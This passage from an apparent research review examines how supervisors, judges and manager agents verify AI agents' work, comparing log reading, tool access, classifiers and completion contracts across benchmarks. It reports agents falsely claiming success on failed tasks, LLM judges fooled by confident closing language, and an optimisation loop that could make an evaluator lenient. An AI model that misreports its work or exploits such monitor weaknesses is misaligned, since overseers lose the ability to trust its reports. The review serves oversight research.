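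Without tools, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek both scored an F1 of about 60 on the file tasks. A judge that accepted every run would have scored 62, since the error rates imply that 58 of the 129 runs succeeded. With tools, GPT-5 mini scored 67.5 and DeepSeek 72.6.

A stronger model can partly make up for not having tools. Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the text-only judges, scored 75.1, above GPT-5 mini with tools and below DeepSeek with tools. Shi and colleagues did not test Gemini 3 Pro with tools, so its score does not show that tools are unnecessary. They tested four other models with and without tools on three of the task groups, and tools improved the score in 11 of 12 comparisons. The exception was Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the file tasks, where the score fell from 69.8 to 62.7. The agent framework also mattered. In a different framework, GPT-5 mini scored 51.1 with tools on one group of web tasks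 and 60.8 without them.

Raising the limit on DeepSeek's tool-use turns improved its score on every task group tested, with the largest gains when the limit was low. More reasoning did not raise scores steadily. GPT-5 mini scored 72.4 at low reasoning effort, 76.0 at medium and 73.8 at high, and DeepSeek scored about 77 with its thinking mode on or off.

### Errors that remain when the judge can look

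Shi and colleagues classified the errors DeepSeek made when it had access to tools. Whether its thinking mode was on or off, at most 27 percent of the errors in any task group came from failing to call a needed tool. The other 73 to 100 percent came from misreading a tool's output or reasoning badly from correct evidence.

In one task, an agent had to move every file with duplicate content into a separate folder. The judge compared the files, found seven duplicate pairs and saw that one file from each pair was still in its old place. It considered the strict reading of the task, under which this was a failure, but passed the run because it judged the agent's reading defensible.

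Another agent had to find and fix a bug in a machine-learning program but made an unrelated change. The judge read hundreds of lines to work out what the change did and never examined the faulty layer. The judge had access to all the code, but the agent's edit determined where it looked. A supervisor that reads "fixed the fee calculation" and opens only the fee calculation could miss a bug elsewhere in the same way.

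*Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments* (Dücker, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) examines which kinds of check stay difficult under different kinds of access. In 24 investment-banking jobs, agents had to produce spreadsheets, slides and documents. Experts had written 2,464 yes-or-no criteria for these jobs. Two bankers judged every criterion independently and agreed on 92.1 percent of them, and a senior reviewer settled the rest. The study also included 396 criteria from 24 personal-productivity jobs, such as sending messages and booking appointments.

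The four systems in the comparison all use language models to judge each criterion. AutoRubric reads the log, including the recorded tool responses, but can't open the files. Archipelago reads a list of changed files and text extracted from them. Agent-as-a-Judge opens files by following a fixed sequence of steps. Gandalf, which Dücker and colleagues built, uses a terminal in a copy of the agent's workspace and chooses which files to open. The table gives the percentage of wrong verdicts.

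| System | Recalculating a figure (banking) | Tracing a value between sheets or files (banking) | All banking criteria | All productivity criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoRubric | 11.8 | 14.1 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| Archipelago | 9.0 | 14.5 | 10.3 | 21.8 |
| Agent-as-a-Judge | 19.3 | 28.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 |
| Gandalf | 7.0 | 15.4 | 9.2 | 5.3 |

On the banking jobs, AutoRubric saw only the log but came within two points of Gandalf and did much better than Agent-as-a-Judge, which could open the files. A log of office work contains much of the work itself because the agent writes each number through a tool call. When the criterion was whether a given number was correct, AutoRubric's error rate was 5.9 percent and Gandalf's was 4.8 percent. The gap was wider for properties that depend on how the finished file fits together. On accounting conventions, such as whether a balance sheet balances, AutoRubric's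 error rate was 16.2 percent and Gandalf's was 10.9 percent. Every system had difficulty tracing a value between sheets or files, and opening the files gave no advantage.

Archipelago's error rate doubled on the productivity jobs. Much of the evidence for those jobs was about what the agent's tools had done, such as whether they had sent a message, and text extracted from files often doesn't show that. The log does, which probably explains why AutoRubric stayed accurate.

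Dücker and colleagues also removed some of Gandalf's tools, including its direct access to market data and company filings. The judge's F1 for detecting unmet criteria stayed between 0.873 and 0.881 whether or not it had those tools or written guidance on banking conventions. The researchers suggest this is because the agent had already saved the data it retrieved to the workspace, and because many criteria state the expected value. An agent could alter its saved copies, however, so this result can't show that a supervisor would do as well without checking the source. With the guidance, the judge flagged more criteria as unmet, which caught more real faults and raised more false alarms.

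The choice of model made a larger difference, with Gandalf's F1 ranging from 0.719 to 0.895. Checking all 24 banking jobs once with Gandalf and Gemini 3 Flash cost $9.81, about 70 percent of the cost of producing the work. AutoRubric cost $80.92 with the same model because it resends the whole log for every criterion.

The systems differ in more than access, and Dücker and colleagues caution that their comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one design choice. They also built the winning system, and the productivity data are not public. Experts had already given the judges a list of everything that needed checking, which a supervisor often lacks. A supervisor given only the instruction "build the merger model" would first have to come up with those hundred or so criteria.

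### False success

A supervisor most needs to catch confident claims of success about work that failed. Advani measured how common these claims are in tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. The data cover 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. In 1,730 runs, the system did not end in the required state. In 616 of these failures, the agent claimed in its closing message to have completed an action. That is 36 percent of the failures and about 6 percent of all runs. In another 753 failures the agent admitted that it had not finished, and the rest were ambiguous.

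The share of failures ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a reasoning model. In its reasoning, Qwen3-Max-Thinking tended to explain why the action should have succeeded without checking whether it had.

In the airline and retail simulations, 45 to 48 percent of failures were false successes, compared with 3 percent, or 15 cases, in the telephone simulation. The simulated telephone customer can also act on the system and check its state, so an agent that wrongly claims to have restored service may soon hear from the customer that it hasn't. Independent checking may therefore reduce false claims as well as expose them. Advani treats this as a hypothesis because the telephone jobs differ from the others in many ways and there is only one such simulation.

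The figure was higher on AppWorld, the benchmark of everyday apps in which agents write "success" or "fail" into a status field. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (75.8 percent) of the 1,879 failed runs with a usable status. This count excludes runs in which the agent wrote nothing, as well as two agent designs that always write "success" when they finish. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3.

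Five models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini) then judged whether agents had completed their tasks in 295 of the tau2-bench runs. In the basic version, they read the whole transcript, including the tools' responses. Advani scored them by AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one, counting a tie as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

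The best score by any judge was 0.640, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached when Advani removed the agent's closing message from the transcript. Sonnet scored 0.576 on the whole transcript. GPT-4o scored 0.521 without the closing message and 0.488 with it. Telling Sonnet to work through the transcript turn by turn gave 0.590, and a checklist gave no improvement. Even with the benchmark's own specification of the task, including the actions the agent should have taken, Sonnet scored only 0.632.

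The judges relied heavily on the agent's tone. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated transcripts with confident closing language 0.27 to 0.36 points more complete than transcripts in which the agent admitted a problem, regardless of what had actually happened. They were therefore more likely to reject failed work when the agent admitted the failure than when it claimed success.

### Why these judges did worse than the log reader

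Advani's judges saw the tool responses, as Mohammadi's step-checking judge did, but scored barely above chance. Part of the difference is that each fault planted for Mohammadi's judge broke a rule it had just read, so it only had to compare one step with one rule. A real agent may make a series of permitted calls and change the wrong reservation, or leave out the last of several changes the customer asked for. The judge then has to work out what the final state should have been and notice what is missing. Mohammadi's judge also did much worse on the few faults that nobody had planted.

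The instructions also differed. Mohammadi required the judge to write out its reasoning on every step before the verdict, while most of Advani's prompts asked for a one-line answer. The turn-by-turn prompt did ask for an analysis, but it raised Sonnet's score only slightly, so written reasoning alone doesn't explain the gap. However, the three models that received the full task specification had to answer in one line, and the two reasoning models never received it. So no judge had both a list of what should have happened and space to compare it with the log before answering. The log reader that judged the banking criteria came closer to having both, and it was right about 89 percent of the time.

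These results are consistent with each other if a log helps a judge only when the judge compares it with something specific, such as a rule, a criterion or a claim in the reply. A supervisor given a long log and asked "Is this finished?" may learn little from the log and rely on the tone of the last message instead.

### Classifiers that read only text

Advani also trained simple classifiers, which did better than the language models. One counts words and pairs of words in a run and learns which ones are associated with false success. It reached an AUROC of 0.83 on tau2-bench tasks outside its training data, and takes about a millisecond per run, compared with four seconds for a language-model judge. A similar classifier for AppWorld, which uses only the sequence of the agent's calls, reached 0.95.

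This is consistent with the claim that a supervisor needs independent evidence. The classifier's only input when it judges a run is text, but it learned from thousands of runs that the benchmark had already checked against the database. Those checks are independent evidence, and training on them taught the classifier which patterns tend to accompany failure. It still can't tell apart two runs with the same text, so the identical-view argument holds. A language-model judge that hasn't been trained on such labels has to guess which patterns matter, and these judges treated confidence as a good sign.

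However, part of the classifier's score could come from recognising phrases that were used to create the labels. The benchmark's database check determined whether a run had failed, and failures were then labelled false successes if the closing message matched text patterns for phrases such as "has been processed". Every false success therefore contains a phrase of that kind, while a real success may not, for instance when the right outcome was to refuse a refund. A human check of 200 failures agreed with the patterns on 91.5 percent, so the labels are reasonable, but the classifier could still benefit from recognising the phrases.

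Advani tested whether the classifier relied on a few telltale phrases or on the closing message. Masking the 30 most influential words and phrases lowered the AUROC from 0.940 to 0.939, and training on everything except the closing message gave 0.924. These results suggest that it did not rely heavily on either, but both tests used a random split in which runs of the same task could appear in both training and testing. A classifier can do well on such a split by remembering which tasks usually fail.

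The AppWorld result is weaker evidence than a score of 0.95 would normally be. The test compared failed runs that reported success with failed runs that reported failure, so a supervisor could tell them apart by reading the status field. The test is also unfair to the language-model judges, whose best score was 0.54. Because all 200 runs they saw had failed, a perfect judge would have answered "not completed" every time and, if equally confident in each answer, scored 0.5.

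In the same study, if a supervisor flags 10 percent of tau2-bench runs for human review, the classifier catches 72 percent of the false successes and the best judge 13 percent. But the published precision figures imply that false successes made up about 7 percent of the runs in the classifier's test and about 45 percent in the judge's, where even a perfect judge that flagged 10 percent of runs could have caught less than a quarter of them. The AUROC gap between 0.83 and 0.64 is the better guide because AUROC doesn't depend on how common false successes are. All five judges are also older than the strongest models that Dücker and colleagues tested, and newer ones may do better.

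The classifier transfers poorly between settings. When it was trained on airline runs and tested on retail runs, or the reverse, its AUROC was about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new setting raised it to 0.83. To use such a classifier for refunds, a supervisor would therefore first have to check a few hundred refunds against the ledger. It could then use the classifier to choose which of the others to look up. If the classifier flagged 10 percent of them, about half of the flagged refunds would be fine.

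## Experiments on whole teams with a managing agent

The judges in those four studies read finished runs and gave a verdict. A managing agent also divides the work and combines the results, and it can make mistakes in either task. Researchers who measure the whole team see the manager's net effect, but can't easily tell how much of it comes from checking.

### Five kinds of team on one budget

*Towards a science of scaling agent systems* (Kim and Liu, 2026) reports a controlled comparison by researchers from Google and several universities. The January 2026 version covered 180 configurations, each a combination of a model, a type of team and a set of tasks. The current version covers 260 configurations on six sets of tasks, with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models mostly from 2025. The table gives each team's average number of turns and the share of tasks it completed.

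| Team | Who reads whose work | Turns | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 7.2 | 46.6% |
| Unmanaged team | Nobody, until a last step merges the three workers' results | 11.4 | 37.0% |
| Peer team | Three workers read one another's results over three rounds of debate | 26.1 | 47.7% |
| Managed team | A manager reads three workers' results, for up to five rounds | 27.7 | 46.3% |
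| Managed team with peer links | A manager reads the workers' results, and some workers also exchange messages | 44.3 | 45.2% |

In the managed team, the manager splits the task, reads what each worker returns, cross-checks the reasoning and decides whether to order another round. The workers report only to the manager, so the manager cross-checks text that the workers produced.

The researchers gave every team the same tools, which returned responses in the same form, so that differences in outside feedback could not explain the results. This was a sensible control for a study of team structure, but outside feedback is what matters most for the claim about supervisors, and the study did not vary it.

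Every team also had the same reasoning budget, about 4,800 tokens (word fragments) per trial, so the manager's checking left fewer tokens for the workers. But the budgets were probably less equal than that. The study reports that the managed team completed almost the same share of tasks as the single agent, but less than a third as many tasks per 1,000 tokens. This implies that managed teams used about three times as many tokens in all, perhaps because the reasoning budget doesn't count some of the messages between agents.

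On average, adding a manager to an unmanaged team raised the completion rate by about nine points, but only to the level of one agent working alone. Teams whose agents read one another's work did at least as well without a manager as managed teams did.

### Where a manager helped and where it hurt

The results differ greatly between tasks, which the averages don't show. The next table gives the single agent's completion rate and the relative change when a team did the work.

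| Task set | Single agent | Unmanaged team | Managed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (questions for a junior analyst) | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Workbench (email, calendar and other office tasks) | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (finding facts across websites) | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
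| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

The finance questions were easy to divide into parts. In one run, a worker analysed the news, another read company filings, a third assessed the effect on operations, and the manager combined their findings. The unmanaged team completed about 55 percent of the finance tasks and the managed team 63 percent, so roughly 20 points of the managed team's 28-point gain came from dividing the work and 8 from adding a manager. Kim and Liu, however, credit central coordination with this 81 percent gain.

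In PlanCraft, each crafting step uses up materials that later steps need. Splitting the reasoning budget between several agents left each with too little to keep track of the inventory. A manager reduced the loss in performance, but the team still completed only 28 percent of the tasks, half as many as a single agent.

Managed teams beat unmanaged ones on five of the six sets, all but Terminal-Bench. The Terminal-Bench results, like those for SWE-bench, come from 20 tasks per model. The study estimates the uncertainty for one model and one team there at about 20 points either way, so the managed team's losses to a single agent on Terminal-Bench could be partly chance.

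The firmest statistical result is that teams help less where a single agent already does well, with the turning point at a completion rate of about 45 percent. Part of the reason may be that a reviewer has fewer errors to catch when most of the work is right. In a later test on the web-search tasks, three newer models all did better with a manager. GPT-5.2 rose only from 45 to 48 percent, while Gemini 3 Flash rose from 34 to 48 percent.

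The study also measured errors by type. Managed teams omitted facts they had already established at a rate of 8.3 percent, compared with 15.8 to 25.2 percent for the baseline. Contradictions fell to 9.1 percent from a baseline of 12.3 to 18.7 percent. Numerical errors, defined as results more than 5 percent from the true value, fell only to 18.3 percent from 20.9 to 24.1 percent. A manager can notice an omission or a contradiction by comparing the workers' texts, but a wrong number may look no different from a right one. This pattern matches what the formal argument implies for a manager that reads reports, though some of the numerical errors were accumulated rounding that a careful manager could have recalculated.

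### What 17.2 and 4.4 measure

Later work often cites this study's error-amplification factors, 17.2 for unmanaged teams and 4.4 for managed ones, as evidence for managers. In their January post, Kim and Liu define error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result, and describe the manager as a "validation bottleneck" that catches errors on the way. Banu cites both factors alongside a theorem in which amplification is a team's chance of failure divided by a single agent's.

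The factors do not measure wrong answers. A single agent failed 53.4 percent of the tasks, so even a team that failed every task would have failed only 1.9 times as often. The unmanaged team failed 63.0 percent, or 1.18 times the single agent's rate, and the managed team failed 53.7 percent, or 1.01 times. A ratio of 17 was not possible on any set of tasks in the study, because it would require a single agent that fails less than 6 percent of the time, and the lowest average failure rate was 37 percent.

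In the current version of the study, the two factors are "trace-level" values that the researchers computed from the tokens in the agents' logs. They describe the steps teams wrote out before answering, and aren't a simple count of extra work. The study measures extra work separately, as overhead, and on that measure the order is reversed. Unmanaged teams took 58 percent more turns than a single agent, and managed teams took 285 percent more. The paper has also defined amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities, which probably explains much of the confusion.

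Each type of team has one amplification value, which the researchers applied to all six sets of tasks. When they tried to predict completion rates from the measured properties of teams, this value had no significant effect of its own (p = 0.66). They concluded that other features of coordination explain the differences between teams better.

The ratio of the two factors, about 3.9, is not a detection rate, so it does not show that managers catch about three quarters of their workers' errors.

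The study also has a more modest result on errors in the ordinary sense, which it measured with a checker for each set of tasks. Compared with a single agent, the factual error rate was 22.7 percent lower on average in teams where a manager or the workers' peers read the work, and 4.6 percent higher in unmanaged teams. The largest reduction, 31.4 percent, was on the finance questions. This is fair evidence that having someone read the work removes some errors. It doesn't show that a manager in particular helps, because the average combines managers and peers, and the reduction in errors did not lead to more completed tasks overall.

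### Failures that begin with the manager

Managers also cause failures. In *Recognize Your Orchestrator*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failed runs in four kinds of agent system, built for writing research reports, producing code, browsing the web and answering questions from documents. They attributed 32.4 percent of the failures to the workers and a substantial majority to the manager, which they call the orchestrator.

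They then tested many models as managers of the same seven workers on 679 tasks. A pipeline of agents had built these tasks backwards from known answers, so software could check the result of each intermediate step. One score measured how well a manager detected its workers' errors and recovered from them. Managers with high scores could still lead teams that completed few tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 97 out of 100 and completed 29 percent of the tasks, while Kimi K2 scored 95 and completed 10 percent. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed the most, 44 percent, with a score of 92.

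Managers often had trouble deciding what to do next. Several did well on the first step but much worse on the second, where DeepSeek V3.1's accuracy fell from 92 to 22 percent. Zhu and colleagues blame poor oversight of long plans and the growing amount of text that the manager has to read. Longer reasoning seemed to make this worse. When they set GPT-5 to think less, it used about 69 percent fewer tokens and its share of correct steps rose from 25 to 30 percent. This matters for any plan to give managers more evidence, because a raw log adds to the text they must read, while a single ledger entry adds very little.

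A result from the Google study doesn't fit this diagnosis well. On the web-search tasks, the researchers built managed teams from a stronger and a weaker model of the same company, then swapped the roles. Teams did better with the stronger model among the workers than as the manager, by 42 to 37 percent for Anthropic's models, 23 to 18 for Google's and 21 to 19 for OpenAI's. These differences are small for 100 tasks, and web search may depend more on the workers than other jobs do. Still, even if the manager causes most failures, a better model in that role may not prevent them.

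*OS-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of repetitive computer work, had a manager split jobs such as filling in an expense report into one subtask per receipt and hand them to workers one at a time. This mostly produced worse results than leaving the job to a single agent. In one run, a worker left the form's numerical fields filled in for later receipts. The next worker found a form that looked complete and took its instruction to mean that it should only upload the receipt. A manager with access to the form's state might have stopped this failure. The experimenters then gave the workers a demonstration of the correct procedure, but a worker that started from a corrupted form still had no information about the earlier error.

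*MAS-Orchestra* (2026) found that a trained manager created more subordinates as tasks grew more complex and largely matched the tasks' structure, but its teams did not necessarily beat a single agent.

The best-known attempt to classify such failures is *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* by Cemri and colleagues (2025), which sorts them into three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faults in verifying that the task is done. According to the survey *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an early version covered five open-source frameworks on 150 tasks, and expert annotators identified 14 kinds of failure. Cemri and colleagues also tried better role definitions and orchestration, but found that these alone were insufficient. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes the later dataset as more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven frameworks.

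*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies this classification and gives the share of failures in each group. Verification faults made up 23.5 percent of failures, including 8.2 percentage points from missing or incomplete verification and 9.1 from incorrect verification, in which an agent approves wrong output. These rates are for the paper's own agents and may not hold for other systems. If they are typical, about one failure in six comes from a missing or incorrect check, and a manager with better evidence could prevent at most those failures.

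Such shares are hard to use as an estimate of what verification is worth. When a worker ignores its instructions and no one notices, an annotator can classify the failure as the worker's mistake or as a missing check. A good check might have caught this failure and many others in the first two groups. For the same reason, the 32.4 percent that Zhu and colleagues assign to workers doesn't show that managers are at fault for accepting false reports. Choosing the wrong worker and believing a false report both count as manager errors, but only the second has to do with evidence.

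### How close the designs come to varying access

Managed and unmanaged teams differ in several ways at once: how they divide the work, how many rounds they run, what messages they send and whether they have a checker. The manager may also see more of the workers' text, but it gains no new kind of evidence. Even if managed teams clearly did better, the comparison would not show whether access to the ledger, for example, would have improved their results.

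Zhu and colleagues came closer in a side experiment. They replaced the workers' intermediate results with true evidence before the manager read them, and in another version they inserted noise. They measured, in bits, how uncertain the manager was about which worker to call next. The size of the initial swing in this uncertainty, estimated by fitting a curve, fell from 3.16 to 0.49 with true evidence and rose to 9.85 with noise. The quality of the evidence therefore affects how a manager plans. But the experiment gave the manager no way to find out that a report was false, and it measured the manager's uncertainty rather than the team's errors.

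*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes another experiment, which varied the routes evidence could take. Researchers planted faults in the messages between agents, over 29,000 runs. Flat teams, which have no hierarchy, still completed 53 percent of their tasks, while chains of agents and hierarchical teams completed about 3 percent. The proposed explanation is that flat teams had another path that preserved the evidence. In 21 percent of the failures, there was no immediate sign of a problem. The gap between teams is large enough to take seriously and is consistent with the data-processing inequality. However, flat and hierarchical teams differ in other ways too, so the extra path may not explain the whole gap.

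*Can AI Scientists Coordinate at Runtime?* (2026) describes two recorded runs in which a research team's reviewing agent caught an error by checking files or data rather than relying on what an agent had claimed. In one run, the reviewer found that the report file held only 39 bytes, although the code, analyses and figures existed. The next agent then reported writing 337 lines, and the recorded file changes confirm that it produced a report. In the other run, the reviewer noticed that the report gave a standard error of 0.011 where the data gave 0.015, but the team's planning then stalled. The paper presents these runs as illustrations and makes no claim about how common they are.

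A manager given more evidence may not act on it. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) found in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* that managers often relied on the identity a subordinate displayed rather than on the evidence. When another subordinate had contradicted a risky response, managers still acted on the response in 72 percent of cases.

The comparison of judges with and without tools in the previous section remains the closest test of the effect of access itself, because each model judged the same runs both ways.

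### An experiment that would settle it

A decisive experiment would keep the team the same and change only what the manager can look at. The tasks need an environment, such as the refund desk, where software can check the final state. The experimenters first run the subordinates once, save each report, log and final state, and use software to determine which reports are false. They then give the same saved work to several versions of one manager, all with the same model, instructions and token limit.

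| Version | What the manager can use |
|---|---|
| Report only | The request and the subordinate's report |
| Report and a second look | The same, with an instruction to review it again |
| Report and log | The report and the software's record of calls and responses |
| Optional ledger | The report and a read-only tool for the payment ledger |
| Supplied ledger entry | The report and the relevant entry, which software looks up |

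The second look uses the same budget as the versions with evidence, so that the effect of extra effort isn't mistaken for the effect of extra information. If managers do better with the optional ledger than with the second look, access to the ledger helped. If they do better when given the right entry than with the optional ledger, they often didn't check the ledger, or they looked up the wrong order. If a manager does no better even when given the right entry, the problem is its judgement, and more access wouldn't help.

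The experimenters would report both the false-acceptance and false-alarm rates for every version. The weak form of the claim predicts that the manager with the ledger accepts far fewer false reports without rejecting many more true ones. To test the strong form, the experimenters would also compare false reports with identically worded true ones, which managers without evidence should tell apart no better than chance. The practical importance of the strong form depends on how many naturally occurring false reports have an identically worded true counterpart, which is unknown.

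If a manager with only the report accepts half of the false reports and one with the ledger accepts 30 percent, the experiment needs about 90 false reports per version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the 5 percent significance level. About 6 percent of runs in Advani's customer-service data were false successes, so the experiment would need roughly 1,450 runs, which is manageable. Every version can review the same runs. Planting errors would take fewer runs, but judges caught planted errors far more easily than natural ones.

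In a second stage, the manager would run the team live and could reject work and order another attempt. The outcome would be the share of tasks whose final state is right, at a given total cost. This stage needs many repetitions of each task. *When Agents Coordinate* (2026), a study of agents that write code together, found that results from two sessions agreed closely when the task fixed how the agents had to work together, but varied widely when it left that open. Under one set of conditions, teams of eight changed 18.0 files per run in one session and 4.3 in the other. With one run per task, a difference that large could hide the effect of the ledger or be mistaken for it.

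The live stage also needs a version in which the subordinates know that the manager can read the ledger. Some may then report more honestly. If so, the manager would catch fewer false reports, but customers would still be better off.

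## Systems built so that the manager collects its own evidence

None of the team experiments varied what a manager could inspect, but several groups have built systems in which the manager, or software working for it, collects evidence that the subordinate did not write. Papers about these systems can show that a design works on the tasks its builders chose, but seldom why it works, because the builders usually add a planner, a memory and new instructions along with the evidence and compare the whole package with a simpler system.

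### Following the procedure and getting the result

*The Responsibility Vacuum* distinguishes software that confirms an agent followed a procedure from software that confirms the result is right. In one example of the first kind, the software accepts a job when the agent's output contains the word "COMPLETE", no tasks remain open, and the claim of completion has held through at least two confirmations. An agent asked to issue a refund could meet all three conditions without issuing it. Another example accepts any output that contains "tests: pass", whether or not any tests ran. Both examples are schematic, and the paper contains no measurements, so it can't show how common such checks are.

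*Bounded Loops* (2026), a design for agent software with spending limits, makes the smallest useful change. A job counts as done only if a check has recorded a verdict for every step, regardless of what the worker claims. This guarantees that each verdict came from a check, but not that the check is sound. As a precaution, the paper's test script reports nothing until one run has finished and another has halted, as each should. A supervisor could likewise try its ledger query first on an order that has no refund, to confirm that the query doesn't pass.

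### Fixing the evidence in advance

*Can AI Agents Deliver Verifiable Network-Wide Outcomes Across Authority Boundaries?* (Zhang, Huang and Qiu, 2026) presents EvidenceNet, a system for computer networks in which each agent can configure and observe only one router. An agent may configure its router successfully while the route it should have announced never reaches the other routers.

Each task comes with a completion contract, a fixed list of observations that must hold at the end. Each entry specifies the router to query, the exact command, the rule for passing and how recent the answer must be. After the agents have made their changes, ordinary software sends the commands and stores the complete responses. A language model then reads the records and marks each one as supporting the result or not. A gate accepts the job only if every observation is present, comes from the right router,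 was made after the last change and passes its rule, and the model has marked the records as supporting the result. The model can therefore block a job, but it can't overrule a failed rule. The evidence comes from the routers, and the people who wrote the contract decide how much is enough.

The researchers tested the design by replaying 45 recorded runs on live simulated networks, and a separate evaluator judged the outcomes. EvidenceNet accepted all 32 runs that had worked and rejected all 13 that had not. A baseline that saw only the configuration commands and their immediate results rejected all 45. Both caught every failure, so the measured benefit of the new evidence was that successful runs were accepted. A more lenient baseline using the same records might have accepted many good runs and some bad ones, but the researchers did not test one.

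Thirteen failures is also a small sample, so accepting none of them is compatible with a true false-acceptance rate as high as 25 percent. The contract and the evaluator encode the same task requirements, so their perfect agreement shows that the mechanism works when the contract is complete. If the contract omits a requirement, the gate will accept work that does not meet that requirement.

### The refund under a completion contract

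In the refund case, where the shop owes the customer $34 after its fee, the supervisor writes the contract when it assigns the job, before any report exists.

| What must hold | Where the software looks | Rule for passing |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has her money | Payment ledger, entries for this order | Exactly one settled refund, for $34 |
| The agent checked eligibility first | The harness's log | An eligibility call for this order returned "eligible" before the refund call |
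| The customer knows | Mail server's delivery log | The server delivered a message to her address after the refund settled |
| Nothing else changed | Ledger entries made by this agent | No entries for other orders |

The subordinate reports "Refund issued, customer notified." The software still runs the four queries. The log shows the eligibility call, and no other order has changed, but the ledger lists the refund as pending, so the job stays open. The next morning the ledger shows that the bank rejected the payment. The supervisor sends that entry to the subordinate, which arranges another payment. The software then repeats all four queries, because the earlier results predate the change. The customer's first email no longer counts, since it announced a refund that failed.

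*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) describes the same problem in withdrawing an agent's access rights. The service that issues the withdrawal can truthfully report that it did while the gateways still let the agent through, so only a check at the gateways can show whether the agent has lost access.

A supervisor that misreads the fee will write the wrong amount into the contract, much as a model repeats its mistakes in the tests it writes. If the supervisor copies the amount from the subordinate's report, checking the ledger shows only that the subordinate paid the amount it reported.

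*When the Consumer Is an Agent* (2026) gives some idea of how much such a check helps. Agents falsely reported completion in 21 of 56 runs under normal conditions and 37 of 56 runs with faults. When software checked the required condition at the moment of the report, false completions fell to one and zero, respectively. The software check was almost bound to do well because the reference standard was the same condition, checked until a deadline, so the more surprising result is how often the self-reports were false.

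### Reviews at set moments

A fixed contract suits jobs whose end state someone can specify. In research or programming, the problem is often a decision made along the way. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, added three kinds of review to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

When the agent has read a plan that it intends to execute, an ambiguity review checks whether the plan leaves an important choice open. An adjustment review takes place before the agent finishes its response if a tool has failed, an ambiguity remains unresolved, or the method has changed materially. A result review follows if the agent has executed a plan, recorded a limitation in its results, made 10 tool calls, or worked for 5 minutes (both thresholds are configurable).

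The evidence comes from the code and the execution records. Software sorts these into linked groups without using a language model. Written instructions list the questions to ask. Codex then judges the answers itself, with no separate supervisor, so this is self-review on a schedule, with better evidence.

Sun and colleagues compared runs with and without the reviews on five tasks adapted from documented failures. In one, the agent had to speed up a series of experiments and verify a live connection to an outside service. All four connection checks passed, and the agent without reviews reported success. With reviews, the agent found that the checks had reused a stored response instead of making a live request, and it withdrew the claim. It did not then make a live request, but it told the user that the connection was unverified. In another task, the agent traced 8 of 80 extra training samples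 to the validation data and rejected the apparent gain.

The researchers ran each task once each way and chose tasks with a known fault, so these cases can't show how often the reviews would raise needless alarms. In a separate test that does measure this, three models read either the raw or the organised records of real programming sessions, 50 with a decision the user should hear about and 50 without.

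| Model | Raw record: decisions caught | Raw record: false alarms | Organised: decisions caught | Organised: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

Both versions draw on the same sessions, so the improvement comes mainly from how the evidence is arranged. Luna raised an alarm almost every time in both versions, so its high catch rate is nearly meaningless.

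### Work that the worker may not certify

In *Argus*, the manager sets the objective, the planner divides it into tasks, the engineer does the work, and the reviewer inspects the resulting files and execution records in a fresh session. The engineer may certify its own work only on low-risk tasks with a passing test, and the software accepts this without a second check. Review is mandatory for tasks that close a project stage and for kinds of work whose rules require it. The planner writes the criteria, and the reviewer answers "done", "continue" or "blocked".

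On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 software repairs, the engineer certified 265 tasks itself and the reviewer handled the other 466. The reviewer accepted 388 of those on first review, sent 43 back and declared 35 blocked. Of the 43 it sent back, 34 later passed the benchmark's own tests. The system solved about 78 percent of all the tasks, compared with 59 percent for the same model in GitHub's Copilot.

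Even if all 34 repaired tasks would otherwise have failed, the reviewer's corrections explain only 4.7 percentage points of that 19-point gap. The rest must come from other differences, such as planning, stored knowledge from earlier tasks and extra computation.

The published figures also imply that at least about 115 failed tasks passed their first check, by either the reviewer or the engineer. A success rate of 78 percent leaves about 160 failed tasks, and at most 44 of these were among the tasks that the reviewer had blocked or sent back. The figures don't show how many each one passed, and the reviewer's false-acceptance rate, which the system's acceptance formula requires, remains unmeasured.

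The reviewer also has limited authority. In one recorded case, it found a more direct way to meet an obligation than the approach the planner had prescribed. The reviewer could reject the work, ask for a revision or escalate, but it couldn't change the task, so the planner's weaker approach was kept.

### Starting from the trace or from the task

*The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (Seong, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluator agent that reads the worker's trace and compares what the worker says it observed with the real state of the environment. This is meant to catch a worker that imagined or misread a screen. The evaluator then checks the environment's final state against success criteria supplied by the task's author. The paper promises experimental results but does not include any.

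The plan's outer loop could undermine the evaluator. It adjusts the whole set-up to raise the best score on a set of tasks, and it may rewrite the evaluator's instructions and the scoring rule, so it could raise the score by making the evaluator more lenient. EvidenceNet avoids this because its agents can't modify the contract.

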